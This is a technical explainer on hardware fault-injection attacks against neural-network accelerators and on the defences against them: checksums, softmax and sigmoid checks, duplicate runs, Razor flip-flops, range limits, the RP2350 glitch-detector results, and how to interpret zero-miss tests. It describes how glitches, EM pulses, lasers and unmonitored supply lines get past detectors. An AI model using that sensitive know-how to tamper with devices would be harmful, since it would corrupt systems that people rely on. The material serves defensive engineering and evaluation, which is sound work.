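The column test misses errors that cancel within a column. If the 43 becomes 47 and the 19 becomes 15, the first column still adds up to 62. Swapping two entries within a column doesn't change its sum either. The row test detects both of these faults, but neither test detects a change to [23 18; 39 54], which leaves all four sums correct even though every entry is wrong. Random faults are very unlikely to form such a pattern.

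The check is more likely to miss a wrong copy of a weight. Suppose a voltage drop makes the chip read the 5 in B as a 9. The first column of C becomes 23 and 55, which add up to 78. If the checksum uses the same wrong copy, the expected total is also 4 × 9 + 6 × 7 = 78, and the test passes. Calculating the row sums of B in advance, while the weights are known to be correct, and storing them makes the error detectable. The rows of C should add up to 41 and 93, but they add up to 45 and 105.

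The column test adds proportionally less work as the matrices grow. In the 2 by 2 example, it adds four multiplications to the original eight. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, and the test adds a million, plus about three million additions. Convolutions are also sums of products, so the same method works for them. However, *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) warns that calculating and comparing checksums may take too long for an edge device, and cites an approximate version that reduces the overhead by 43%.

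### How rounding hides errors

On accelerators that use integers, both ways of calculating the sum give exactly the same result, so the check can treat even a difference of 1 as a fault. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even without a fault, so the check needs a tolerance.

The usual formula for that tolerance fails for the short number formats common in machine learning. It assumes that the number of products in each sum, multiplied by the relative rounding error of one operation, is at most 0.01. With 4,096 products per sum and bfloat16, a 16-bit format, the result is about 32. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) therefore measured the rounding differences in 20,000 fault-free matrix products on an Nvidia T4 graphics processor and used them to estimate the tolerance that would cause one false alarm per million matrix products. Khosla then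 flipped single bits in finished matrix products to see which flips the check would detect.

| Flipped bit | Detected |
|---|---|
| Exponent, upper four bits | 166 of 200 |
| Exponent, lower four bits | 138 of 200 |
| Sign | 156 of 200 |
| Mantissa, upper four bits | 10 of 200 |
| Mantissa, lower three bits | 0 of 200 |

The check detected 76% of the exponent flips, short of the 90% goal Khosla had set before collecting any data. It still missed every flip in the lowest mantissa bits, even when two or four of them flipped at once.

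Even a low false alarm rate also adds up over many products. If a language model performed 200 such products for each word fragment, the check would raise a false alarm about every 5,000 fragments. That is acceptable if the device only repeats the product after an alarm, but not if it shuts down.

Khosla also found that a check can miss some faults if it only tests whether the difference exceeds the tolerance, because flipping an exponent bit can produce an infinite or undefined value. Khosla's own program at first counted some of these cases as undetected, which lowered the apparent detection rate by up to 14 percentage points in some groups of tests. Infinite and undefined values did the most lasting damage in Slooff and colleagues' experiments with learning controllers, so a check must explicitly treat them as faults.

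How much the blind spot matters depends on which bits a glitch corrupts. Timing errors tend to hit the highest bits of a running total, and an integer checksum would detect any single such error. Khosla's check would probably miss most of the mantissa errors on the undervolted RTX 3090 in *Faults That Fortify*, but those errors did almost no harm.

Checksums did worse on real faulty hardware. Khosla cites Ma and colleagues (2025), who ran a checksum on 15 production machines known to corrupt data silently. The checksum missed the corruption on 14 of them, even though the researchers used 32-bit numbers, for which the usual tolerance is valid. Ma and colleagues attributed the misses to errors too small to distinguish from rounding. The faults came from unhealthy machines rather than glitches, so the miss rate does not apply to glitch attacks, but it is a reason not to rely on tests that insert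 bit flips in software.

### Checksums on chips with real timing errors

Engineers have used checksums to detect real timing errors in accelerators meant to run faster or use less power. *Safe Overclocking for CNN Accelerators through Algorithm-Level Error Detection* describes an FPGA accelerator that ran faster than the safe limit of its logic, with a checksum-like test protecting its convolutional layers. The prototype processed up to 60% more data with a negligible increase in area. *Shavette* (Rinkinen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to undervolting.

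Overclocking breaks the same setup condition as a clock glitch, so this is the closest evidence that checksums would work against glitches. The evidence is incomplete because the engineers chose the clock speed and could keep it at a level where errors were rare. An attacker could cause many errors at once or target a step that the checksum doesn't cover.

Much recent research tries to reduce the overhead of these checks by tolerating harmless errors. *ReaLM* (2025) corrects errors in a language model only if they are large or frequent enough to affect its answers, and reports up to 36% better energy efficiency than existing methods. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) puts checksums only on matrix products whose output is no wider than their input, because protecting these products prevents most of the damage from random faults.

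These savings are reasonable for random faults but risky against an attacker, who can target the unprotected layers. A backdoored network, like those of Hommes and colleagues, may also react to an error that looks harmless. A defender should therefore check every layer and compare integer checksums exactly, using the tolerance only to decide whether to repeat the computation.

An ordinary checksum also cannot cover nonlinear steps such as ReLU and softmax, because they do not preserve sums. In a language model, each attention layer, which combines information from different words, applies softmax between two matrix products, so an ordinary checksum cannot cover the whole layer. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) derives a single checksum that covers both products and the softmax between them. This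 checksum increased the area of an attention accelerator by 5.3% and its energy use by less than 1.9%.

### Checking softmax and sigmoid

Softmax deserves a check of its own because a fault there can decide the label. Lee and colleagues used clock glitches to disturb it on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller that recognised handwritten digits. Softmax first calculates an exponential for each class in a loop, adds them up, and then divides each by the total. The glitch ended the first loop after one class. Applied to the road sign scores from earlier, divided by ten and with "speed limit" in first place, the fault has this effect:

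| | Speed limit | Stop | Yield | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentials, no fault | 245 | 493 | 7 | 745 |
| Probabilities, no fault | 33% | 66% | 1% | 100% |
| Exponentials, loop cut short | 245 | 0 | 0 | 245 |
| Probabilities, loop cut short | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first class gets a probability of 100%, whatever the image shows. The digit network's accuracy fell from 95.88% to 16.09%, and most of the images it still classified correctly showed the digit 0, the first class. The accuracy of VGGNet, an image network, fell from 93.3% to 10%, no better than guessing among its ten classes.

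A network that chooses between two classes often instead uses the sigmoid function, y = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), to turn one score x into a probability. Here the glitch made the processor skip the step that changes the sign of x, so a probability of 88% became 12%. Accuracy on images of the digits 0 and 1 fell from 100% to 1.2%.

Lee and colleagues then added checks to both functions. The protected softmax confirms that each loop has gone through all the classes and that the probabilities add up to 100%. The second check alone would miss the fault in the last row of the table, where the faulty probabilities also add up to 100%, so the protected version calculates the exponentials again before dividing. With the wrong total of 245, the probabilities become 100%, 201% and 3%, and their sum of 304% reveals the fault. For sigmoid, the check computes the input from the output with x = log(y / (1 − y)) and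 compares it with the original input. If x was 2 and the faulty y is 0.12, the formula gives −2, so the check fails.

In 10,000 glitch attempts on the protected softmax, the device detected a fault and stopped 9,256 times (92.56%). In the other 744 attempts, it classified 719 images correctly and 25 incorrectly. Lee and colleagues attribute those 25 to the network's ordinary mistakes, which is consistent with its normal error rate of 4.12%, or about 31 images out of 744. The 92.56% is therefore the share of attempts that caused a detectable fault, and the check may not have missed any fault that caused a misclassification. The sigmoid check detected every fault. An earlier version of the work, *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, also tested the softmax check against voltage glitches and reports that it detected them all.

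Each protected function takes about 89% longer, but it runs only once per image, so the whole network hardly slows down. The published program requires the sum to be exactly 1, which caused no trouble on these networks. On others, rounding could make a correct sum slightly larger or smaller, and the check would then need a small tolerance. The check also accepts any scores from the last layer, right or wrong. Because it consists of ordinary instructions, another glitch could make the processor skip it.

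Hidden layers may use sigmoid or a related function, tanh, thousands of times per image, so a check there must take less computation. *MAED* (Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues, 2026) reuses work the chip has already done. A small device often calculates e⁻ˣ as a long sum of terms, and the same terms with different signs give eˣ. If the sigmoid's output y is correct, y / (1 − y) equals eˣ, so the check needs only one more sum, a division and a comparison.

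In simulations, this check detected 99.1% of single bit flips in sigmoid and 96.5% in tanh. It detected 93% of the cases in which the device skipped one term. Many of the missed faults were too small to affect the result. On an FPGA, the check increased the time to compute a sigmoid from 50 to 64 ns and needed about 1% more logic. However, adding it to a small network running on a laptop's graphics processor made inference take about 50% longer.

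Their check for ReLU is weaker. It calculates ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and raises an alarm if the sum is zero but x is not. This detects a fault that forces the output to zero, as in a known laser attack. But if x is 5 and a fault changes the output to 900, the sum is 900 and the check passes. The sum should always equal the absolute value of x, so comparing the two would detect this fault as well.

### Running the network twice

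Running the whole calculation twice and comparing the outputs covers every step between input and output. This requires no knowledge of the network's mathematics, and with integer arithmetic the two results should match exactly. Floating-point results may match too. Khosla ran 44 test calculations repeatedly on one graphics processor, and each gave identical bits every time, though other hardware or software may behave differently.

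The camera in the earlier example has time to run every inference twice, but repetition adds substantial overhead on a busy accelerator. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) reports that duplication on a neural processor adds 20% to 132% overhead, depending on the configuration. The more specialised checks it proposes added 3.55% on average and detected over 98% of the injected errors.

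A second run protects the device only if the attacker can't cause the same error again. At the 1.4% success rate that Liu, Wang and colleagues quote, two independent attempts both succeed about once in 5,000 tries. But Lee and colleagues' softmax glitch worked more than 90% of the time and nearly always gave the label 0, so two glitched runs would usually agree on that wrong label. Starting the second run after a random delay, or processing the classes in a different order, would make the error harder to repeat.

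Two copies of the hardware can run the same computation at the same time and compare results. With three copies, a majority vote can choose the result. Ahmadi and colleagues mention that Tesla's self-driving computers use two. But if the copies share a supply and a clock, one glitch can disturb them at the same step, and identical circuits may then make identical errors, which a comparison would miss. Separate supplies and clocks, or a small time shift between the copies, reduce this risk. Neither comparison nor voting detects a damaged weight in memory that all the copies use.

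A variation called DeepDyve reduces the extra computation by running a small network beside the main one and raising an alarm when their answers differ. The small network makes more mistakes than the main one, so some alarms can be false. If the two disagreed on 5% of normal images, the device would have to repeat one inference in 20. A thesis, *Countermeasures against Fault Injection Attacks in Neural Networks and Processors*, proposes duplicating only selected parts of the network and leaving the rest to other checks.

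### Checking each result as the chip stores it

A checksum detects a fault only after the chip has finished a matrix product. Razor flip-flops, which save energy by letting a chip run close to its timing limit, can detect one almost immediately. *VolTune* (2026) explains that the design pairs the normal flip-flop with a second storage element, the shadow latch, which records the same signal slightly later. If the two values differ, the chip repeats the operation.

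On the example chip, the critical path needs 7.5 ns. Suppose the shadow latch records the signal 2 ns after the clock edge. If a glitch cuts the cycle to 6 ns, the flip-flop may store a wrong value, but the latch records the correct one at 8 ns, and the difference triggers the alarm. If the glitch cuts the cycle to 4 ns, the latch records the signal at 6 ns, before it has settled. The flip-flop and the latch may then hold the same wrong value, which would not trigger the alarm.

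Razor tests the real path with the real data, so unlike a replica circuit, it doesn't rely on an estimate of how slow a multiplier is. But a chip needs a Razor circuit for every flip-flop at risk. An array of 1,024 multiplier units with 24-bit totals would need 24,576 of them. Protecting only the seven highest bits, where Maras and colleagues found nearly all the errors at low voltage, would reduce that to 7,168 but miss the errors that manufacturing differences cause in lower bits. Razor also can't detect a wrong weight that a faulty memory delivers on time.

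Repeating an operation is awkward in an array whose units constantly pass results to one another. *Dynamic Slack-Aware Clocking for Near-Threshold Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)* (2026) contrasts Razor with SCISSORS, a design that builds checksums into the array. SCISSORS spends time calculating checksums instead of repeating operations, and it corrects errors for a whole block or array.

Remainders can also be used to test single results. The 43 in the matrix example is 3 × 5 + 4 × 7. Dividing the two products, 15 and 28, by 9 leaves remainders of 6 and 1, which add up to 7, and dividing 43 by 9 also leaves 7. If a fault changes the 43 to 47, the remainder is 2 and the test fails. The test misses errors that are multiples of 9, but it catches any single-bit flip, because that changes a number by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 9.

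The accelerator design simulated in *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) uses a more elaborate version, which represents each number as a set of remainders and includes a few extra remainders as a check. When the check fails, the chip treats the faulty result as a missing connection and continues. This takes far fewer resources than correcting the error and limits the damage from an enormous wrong number. A device under attack should also count failed checks, because an attacker who causes enough of them could still change the answer.

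### Limits on the values

The check that takes the least computation tests only whether a value is plausible. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a version in which the developers run the network on normal data and record the lowest and highest output of each layer. In use, the device raises an alarm when an output is more than 10% beyond either recorded value. If a layer's outputs ranged from −2,000 to 3,000, the limits would be −2,200 and 3,300.

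Checking that a running total stays within set limits works well for the most dangerous timing errors, which occur in the total's highest bits and push it far outside those limits. The check has to run before the accelerator caps the total at 127, because 127 is a normal value and would pass.

Range limits miss smaller errors. Xie and colleagues found that timing errors in the lower bits stay within the range a network produces in normal use. Some harmful errors in the final scores also stay within the normal range. If normal images sometimes produce scores of 90, a limit would not catch the bit flip that gave "yield" 84 points in the road sign example. It would also miss a fault that replaces a large value with zero.

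Maras and colleagues propose preventing the largest errors instead of detecting them. They adapt the network so that its totals fit into fewer bits, and the hardware then masks the highest bits. This keeps the network accurate, but a device that relied on it alone would not detect tampering.

The Delft thesis looks for units that are active more or less often than usual. This may reveal an attack that disturbs a large part of the calculation, but a glitch of two clock cycles, like the one in *Derailed*, might change too few units in a hidden layer to stand out.

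### Between the last check and the output

A device could use checksums for the matrix products, identities for the nonlinear functions and limits on the values in between, and still give a wrong answer. Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) used a clock glitch to make a chip skip one class during the final comparison of scores. Every score was already correct by then, so checks on the scores would not have detected the fault.

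Protecting the final choice of class takes little extra computation. After choosing a class, the chip can go through the scores again in reverse order and confirm that none is higher than the winner's. For 1,000 classes, this adds about 1,000 comparisons to the millions or billions of multiplications the network already performs. The chip can also store two copies of the winning class and its score, then compare them just before sending the label, to detect a fault that changes one copy in the meantime. An attacker would then have to disturb the original comparison and its repetition in matching ways without triggering the voltage or clock monitors during either one.

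## Which faults do the monitors miss?

Voltage and clock monitors miss faults for five main reasons. The disturbance may be too local to reach a monitor, or it may arrive through an unmonitored supply line. The alarm threshold may be too loose. The monitor, or the circuit that carries its alarm, may fail. Some faults change memory contents while voltage and clock stay normal.

Several of these gaps appeared in public tests of the RP2350, a microcontroller with built-in glitch detectors. Raspberry Pi launched it in August 2024 and offered a prize to anyone who could read a secret value from a locked chip. The results show how well the detectors work, but they don't show how often a classifier would give a wrong label, because the chip was not running a neural network.

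### Four detectors on the RP2350

The RP2350 has four glitch detectors spread across the silicon, according to Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350’s security features* (2025). Each contains two latches, which store one bit each, and a gate that compares the bits. If a glitch flips only one bit, the detector triggers immediately. A glitch that flips both leaves them equal at first, but one latch receives its own output back through an extra delay, so the bits differ in the next clock cycle and the detector triggers then.

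Once the detectors are armed, the processor core restarts if any of them triggers, according to Embassy's *Struct GlitchDetector*. The owner can choose among four sensitivity levels.

The security company IOActive (2025) glitched the core's supply voltage while the chip ran a simple counting loop. A wrong count with no detector triggered was a miss. IOActive searched for the glitches that escaped most often at each level:

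| Sensitivity | Response of the detectors | Highest rate of undetected faults per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Never triggered | Almost 14% |
| Second | Never triggered | Much the same, in one short test |
| Third | Often only one, two or three triggered | Nearly 7% |
| Highest | Almost always all four triggered | About 1 in 625,000 |

Even with only 1 in 625,000 attempts producing an undetected fault, IOActive needed slightly less than six hours on average to produce one in the laboratory, because it could make about 30 attempts per second. The conditions favoured the testers, who controlled the chip completely, could reset it quickly, and ran a program that repeated the vulnerable instruction every few clock cycles. IOActive estimates that a real attack might take several months.

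This type of fault is relevant to neural networks, although the rates don't apply to them. A network on a microcontroller also runs in loops, and the softmax fault of Lee and colleagues worked by ending a loop early.

Raspberry Pi also paid the security team Hextree to evaluate the detectors. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports a result that agrees with IOActive's. The highest setting catches many voltage glitches but misses enough to make an attack feasible with some effort. The prize competition brought four valid entries, all of which required physical access. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), by the prizewinners and a Hextree researcher, describes five attacks on the chip's secure boot, the check that lets only approved software start. The attacks used voltage glitches, electromagnetic pulses and a laser. Raspberry Pi said it had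 "revised downward" its estimate of how effective its glitch detection was.

A later version of the chip, A4, fixes most of the weaknesses. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* lists fixes and new defences in the start-up code, and changes to the circuitry around the memory that holds the secrets. It lists no change to the glitch detectors, so IOActive's rates probably still apply.

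### Thresholds that are too loose

On the RP2350, raising the detector's sensitivity by one step cut the highest rate of undetected faults by a factor of about 40,000. Tightening a loose threshold is therefore a simple remedy, but it causes more false alarms. IOActive's results do not include a false alarm rate for the highest setting, and every false alarm would restart the core. An accelerator whose own multipliers lower its supply voltage by a tenth of a volt might not be able to use such a sensitive setting.

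A monitor misses every fault while it is switched off, and the RP2350's detectors are off by default. Raspberry Pi recommends enabling them with a permanent setting in the chip's one-time-programmable memory, because a program can switch them on only after the processor has started, which leaves the first moments unprotected. Raspberry Pi also warns that the detectors are less effective at slower clock speeds, so attacks during slow phases such as start-up are more likely to succeed. This is probably because a slower clock gives the delayed signal inside each detector more time to arrive before the next clock edge.

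Nordic Semiconductor enables the detectors from reset on one of its wireless chips and tunes them to trigger before the logic fails, which is also the idea behind a replica circuit. For another chip, it tells developers to disable the detectors when they are not in use, to save power. That may make sense for a battery-powered sensor that sleeps most of the time, but a camera that runs a network continuously would save almost no power. For example, Thales' *Voltage Glitch Detector*, a circuit that chip designers can license, typically draws less than 2 microamperes, or about 2 microwatts at a supply of 1 V.

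### Why an adaptive monitor also needs a fixed limit

Some monitors, such as the Rice monitor, are designed to adjust to gradual change, so they can miss faults that develop slowly. A tighter threshold cannot fix this, because the threshold moves with the drift.

Suppose the example chip's supply falls from 1.0 to 0.8 V so slowly that the monitor corrects its delay line after every small change. Each correction is harmless by itself and keeps the monitor's readings in the middle of the acceptance window. But the critical path slows from 7.5 ns to about 10 ns, the full length of the clock cycle, so the next small drop causes errors without an alarm.

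Detectors that respond to the speed of a voltage change have a similar gap, because they can miss slow changes. The Thales circuit is specified for slopes from 0.1 to 2 V per nanosecond. A supply that fell by 0.2 V over a microsecond would change 500 times too slowly for it, unless the customer ordered a different range.

Cetin and colleagues recommend that monitors recalibrate only under trusted conditions and within fixed bounds, so that an attacker cannot gradually shift the range they accept. This advice suggests that an adaptive monitor also needs an absolute voltage limit, though that is an inference and not a published test result. Bounds on the delay setting must be wide because heat and age also change gate delay. In their ageing experiment, one converter's reading fell by 44%. Bounds wide enough to allow for that would also let through a large drop in voltage. A comparator with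 a stable reference measures the voltage itself, so a designer can set its limit without allowing for slower gates.

With a limit of 0.85 V, the alarm on the example chip would go off while the critical path still needed only about 9.1 ns. But if aging had slowed the logic by 10%, the path would already need just over 10 ns at that voltage. An old chip would therefore need a higher limit or a replica circuit with a fixed setting, which ages along with the logic.

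Commercial chips already use absolute voltage limits. The detector described in Nordic Semiconductor's *Glitch detector* resets the device when either the external supply or the internal voltage falls below a safe threshold. The RP2350's brownout detector resets the chip when its supply is too low. Raspberry Pi describes it as coarser than the glitch detectors but still useful against tampering with the power supply. These limits require an analogue circuit that designers must adapt to each manufacturing process, and an accelerator that changes its voltage on purpose needs a separate limit for each planned level.

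### Disturbances that do not reach a monitor

Hextree did most of its work on the RP2350 with electromagnetic pulses. A small coil above the chip caused faults so local that they did not disturb the glitch detectors. Kévin Courdesses, a prizewinner in the competition, got past the detectors with a laser.

Four detectors may be too few to cover a whole chip. In *HEED*, by contrast, a single monitor beside a small encryption circuit detected all 144 faults that electromagnetic pulses caused. The difference fits the idea that a monitor works best close to the logic it protects, although the chips and monitors also differed in other ways.

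Even when a disturbance comes through the supply, a monitor close to the target circuit may miss it. *GlitchSnipe*, a 2026 study cited by Cetin and colleagues, found that sensitivity to voltage glitches depends on the location on the chip and the frequency of the disturbance. The wiring and capacitors of the power network can pass a disturbance on to one circuit and weaken it at another. The voltage may therefore drop less at a monitor next to a multiplier array than at the multipliers themselves.

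Three remedies are available, at very different costs:

- **More monitors, tested in place.** Monitors like the Rice design are small, so the greater expense is the testing, because the designer has to disturb the finished chip and check that the monitors react wherever the accelerator computes wrong values.
- **A sensor for electromagnetic pulses.** Nabhan, Dutertre and colleagues (2024), in *EM Fault Injection-Induced Clock Glitches*, explain that a pulse can slow the gates through the power network and can also create false edges in the clock network. Their sensor contains two dummy clock paths on which the signal normally never changes, one to catch upward pulses and the other to catch downward ones. They tested it on an FPGA and describe its area and power consumption as low.
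- **Light sensors against lasers.** He and colleagues cite three designs for protecting encryption circuits, which increased the area by 28%, 20% and 3%. The last used ordinary inverters in an advanced manufacturing process. On an accelerator of 10 square millimetres, 3% would be 0.3 square millimetres, or twice the area of a hundred Rice monitors.

He et al. argue that light sensors are sufficient against most laser attacks because the attacker needs expensive equipment and the defender does not. The RP2350 competition weakens the claim about the attacker's costs. Courdesses built his own laser equipment on a limited budget, and Raspberry Pi lowered its estimate of the cost and complexity of such attacks. Attacking a cheap camera with a laser may still not be worth the expense and effort.

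He et al. lacked the equipment to test their monitor with electromagnetic pulses, which they expect to act much like voltage glitches. That is plausible if a pulse reaches the monitor, but the RP2350 results show that it may not. Ray et al. designed their 54-microwatt detector to detect electromagnetic pulses as well as voltage and clock glitches, but a pulse might also not reach a single copy at one corner of an accelerator.

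Checks on the computation do not depend on where in the array a fault occurs. A checksum over a matrix product therefore detects faults between monitors, provided they occur in a step that the checksum includes.

### Supply lines without a monitor

Many chips have several supply lines. On the RP2350, the memory that stores secret keys and security settings draws power from a different pin than the processor core does, and the glitch detectors do not monitor that supply line. Aedan Cullen, another of the prizewinners, used that line to make the chip ignore its security settings.

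Raspberry Pi had anticipated power faults in this memory and protected it with guard reads. The chip reads a known value close to each important one, and if the known value comes back wrong, it treats the important one as unreliable too. However, the memory could keep returning an old value after its power failed, and this could be the known value. The guard reads then looked correct while the security settings were wrong. Raspberry Pi fixed this in version A4 by changing the circuitry around the memory.

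An accelerator with a separate supply for its weight memory needs a monitor on that supply too. Another detector takes up little silicon, but it needs its own calibration and adds another source of false alarms. Designers can also adapt guard reads by storing known test values among the weights. The RP2350's weakness is a reason to use a different test value in each place, since a memory that keeps returning an old value would then fail the next comparison.

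Nordic Semiconductor's chip with two voltage limits addresses a related problem in the many devices that generate their core voltage on the chip from a higher external supply. A monitor on the external side can miss a drop that begins in the regulator between the external supply and the core. A monitor on the core side detects the drop that matters, but possibly later than one on the external side would.

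### When the monitor or its alarm fails

A monitor shares the chip's power, clock and temperature with the logic it protects, so an attack can disable both at once. Cetin and colleagues therefore consider detection and response separately. Even if a monitor detects an attack, it does not protect the logic unless the response finishes in time.

In *Chypnosis*, a 2026 study, a rapid drop in the supply voltage stopped the clock on several chips while the memory kept its contents. The circuits that should have erased the secrets could not operate without a clock edge. An attacker would use this to read data from the frozen chip, which could include an encryption key or the weights of a private network. The attack would not change the network's predicted label, since a stopped accelerator computes nothing.

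The remedy is a response that works without a clock. *Chypnosis* presents one that detects when the clock stops and immediately clears the sensitive registers. *Chypothermia* showed that temperature changes can disrupt this detector's timing. Heating the surrounding area with ring oscillators reduced the problem, but it takes extra power and logic. The detector also misses short glitches during which the clock keeps running, so it cannot replace the other monitors.

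Designers of a neural network accelerator can treat a missing confirmation from its monitors as an alarm. The accelerator could withhold each label until the monitors confirm that they have checked the whole calculation. If a monitor loses its clock or power, no confirmation arrives and the accelerator doesn't release the label. This delays each answer slightly, and a broken monitor stops the service. The clock circuit of Singh and colleagues fails safely in a comparable way. Under extreme conditions it produces no clock edges, so the encryption stops and gives no faulty result.

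A failed monitor sometimes still appears to work. Cetin and colleagues describe an AMD chip that researchers cooled with liquid nitrogen. An internal clock stopped, and the temperature and voltage readings stayed at their last values, which were plausible, while the chip kept getting colder. On another chip, the clock generator stopped, but the signal that should have reported this did not change.

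Checking whether a reading lies within its limits does not reveal such failures. A health check should also confirm that new readings keep arriving and that they vary a little, as real measurements do. The alarm path needs a separate test. The RP2350 has a register for this. According to Docs.rs' *rp-pac 7.0.0*, it simulates one or more detectors triggering, which resets the core if they are armed. This confirms that an alarm leads to a reset, but not that the latches would detect a glitch. Each test causes a reset, so it is best run at start-up, before the device has loaded its weights.

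Askeland and colleagues found in 2023 that three published replica designs for clock monitors can miss some clock faults, because the disturbance also disrupts the monitor. They suggest generating the clock on the chip with a phase-locked loop, which would filter out most such disturbances. However, very small devices may not have one, and some systems need an external clock to stay synchronised. Another remedy is to combine two complementary replica designs, since at least one of the three designs detected each fault in the study. This adds only a second small circuit.

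Askeland and colleagues reported the problem to Intel, whose Tunable Replica Circuit resembles one of the three designs. They think Intel's processors are unlikely to be affected, because the processors' logic is far faster than the FPGA's in the experiments and the disturbance would have to be correspondingly faster. They add that designing a monitor that provably misses nothing remains an open problem.

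Faults can also change how a monitor interprets its measurements. This matters most for monitors that use machine learning, such as the network that reads clock traces. The closest evidence comes from *Silent Blindness*, in which Zeraatkar, Kamran and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in a different kind of monitor, hardware detectors that recognise malicious software from a processor's activity counters.

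One of these detectors was a decision tree, which classifies inputs through a series of comparisons. The worst single fault reduced the share of malware it detected from 97.0% to 36.9%. About half of the possible faults were silent, meaning that they changed both the detection rate and the false alarm rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, so monitoring the detector's output would not reveal the damage.

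The serious faults were concentrated in a few of the detector's 115 units. Protecting 16 units would reduce the largest loss of detection from 60.1 to 3.3 percentage points. If all units were the same size, keeping three copies of those 16 would add about 28% to the circuit, compared with 200% for tripling all 115. These estimates are optimistic because Zeraatkar and colleagues assumed that the protection always works and did not measure its overhead in real hardware. A simple delay line with a fixed limit has much less logic to protect.

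### Memory faults with a normal voltage and clock

Programs can flip bits in a computer's main memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of cells, an effect known as Rowhammer. The supply voltage and the clock stay within their normal ranges, so none of the monitors described earlier would raise an alarm. Electromagnetic pulses can similarly corrupt stored data. If a stored weight is corrupted, the error affects every image until the device reloads the network.

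Zeraatkar and colleagues list three defences that other researchers have proposed for stored weights, each with a different overhead: integrity hashes, error-correcting codes for the most critical bits, and three copies of the most vulnerable layers.

An integrity hash is a short fingerprint of the stored data that changes if any bit does. It takes almost no memory, but the device has to read all the weights to recompute it. For the camera with 100 megabytes of weights, at one gigabyte per second, a full check takes 100 ms, during which three images arrive. The camera could instead check one megabyte after each image. Each check would take only 1 ms, but checking all the weights would take 100 images, or 3.3 seconds, and the camera could mislabel every image in the meantime.

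A common error-correcting code adds 8 check bits to each 64-bit group of data, using 12.5% more memory. Whenever the chip reads the data, the code corrects one flipped bit per group and detects two, with no waiting time. It can miss three flipped bits in the same group, and a deliberate attack is more likely than a random fault to flip several.

Keeping three copies of the weights uses the most memory for the part it protects. If the vulnerable layers take up 5 of the camera's 100 megabytes, two extra copies add 10 megabytes. A majority vote then gives the right weight even if one copy is badly damaged, but the layers with only one copy remain unprotected.

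Combining an error-correcting code with a slow hash check is a reasonable choice for many devices, because the code corrects single bit flips immediately and the hash eventually finds the rest.

### What a test without misses proves

The MIT accelerator detected every one of 100,000 electromagnetic attacks on its computation. That does not prove a miss rate of zero. If a monitor misses a fraction p of attacks, the chance that n independent attempts include no miss is

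(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest p that is still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, makes this chance equal to 5%. Solving for p gives a simple rule:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a test of 100,000 attempts finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000. A monitor that misses one in 625,000 attempts, as the RP2350's detectors did at their highest setting, would average 0.16 misses in a test of this size and have none about 85% of the time.

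| Attempts without a miss | Miss rate that the test can't rule out | Chance that a monitor with 1 miss in 625,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 99.8% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 20% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.8% |
| 10,000,000 | 3 in 10,000,000 | About 1 in 9 million |

When IOActive attacked the detectors, one of its three series of tests at the highest sensitivity produced no undetected faults. IOActive later attributed this to too few attempts. Someone who saw only that series might have concluded that the detectors caught every fault.

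The MIT group later reported a larger test, with three million clock glitches and no misses. A test of that size would almost certainly have exposed a miss rate of 1 in 625,000. Singh and colleagues found no faults in 10 million encryptions, but they were testing a circuit that prevents faults, so their result puts an upper limit on the rate of faults, not on the rate of missed alarms.

The rule also assumes that the test resembles the attack. An attacker will look for the kind of glitch that the monitor misses most often and then repeat it. Suppose a manufacturer divides 100,000 attempts equally among 1,000 kinds of glitch. Each kind gets 100 attempts, so even if the monitor detects them all, its miss rate for any one kind could still be as high as about 3%. A monitor that missed 2% of one kind would have a 13% chance of detecting all 100. A better test would start broadly and then concentrate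 on the glitches that came closest to going undetected, as IOActive did.

IOActive's figures are undetected faults as a share of all attempts, including attempts that had no effect or crashed the chip. These figures therefore understate the share of faults that the detectors missed. At the lowest sensitivity, almost 14% of attempts caused an undetected fault, but the detectors never triggered, so they missed 100% of the faults.

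The same difference matters when a test finds no missed faults. In *HEED*, the rate of undetected faults could still be as high as about 0.02% per pulse or 2% per fault. The limit per fault is higher because only 144 of the 13,431 pulses caused a fault. The rate per attempt helps to estimate how long an attack would take, while the rate per fault measures the monitor itself. A chip that is hard to disturb can have a very low rate per attempt even if its monitor is useless. To compare two monitors, a buyer therefore needs to know how many attempts each test made, how many faults they caused, and how many of those faults raised no alarm.
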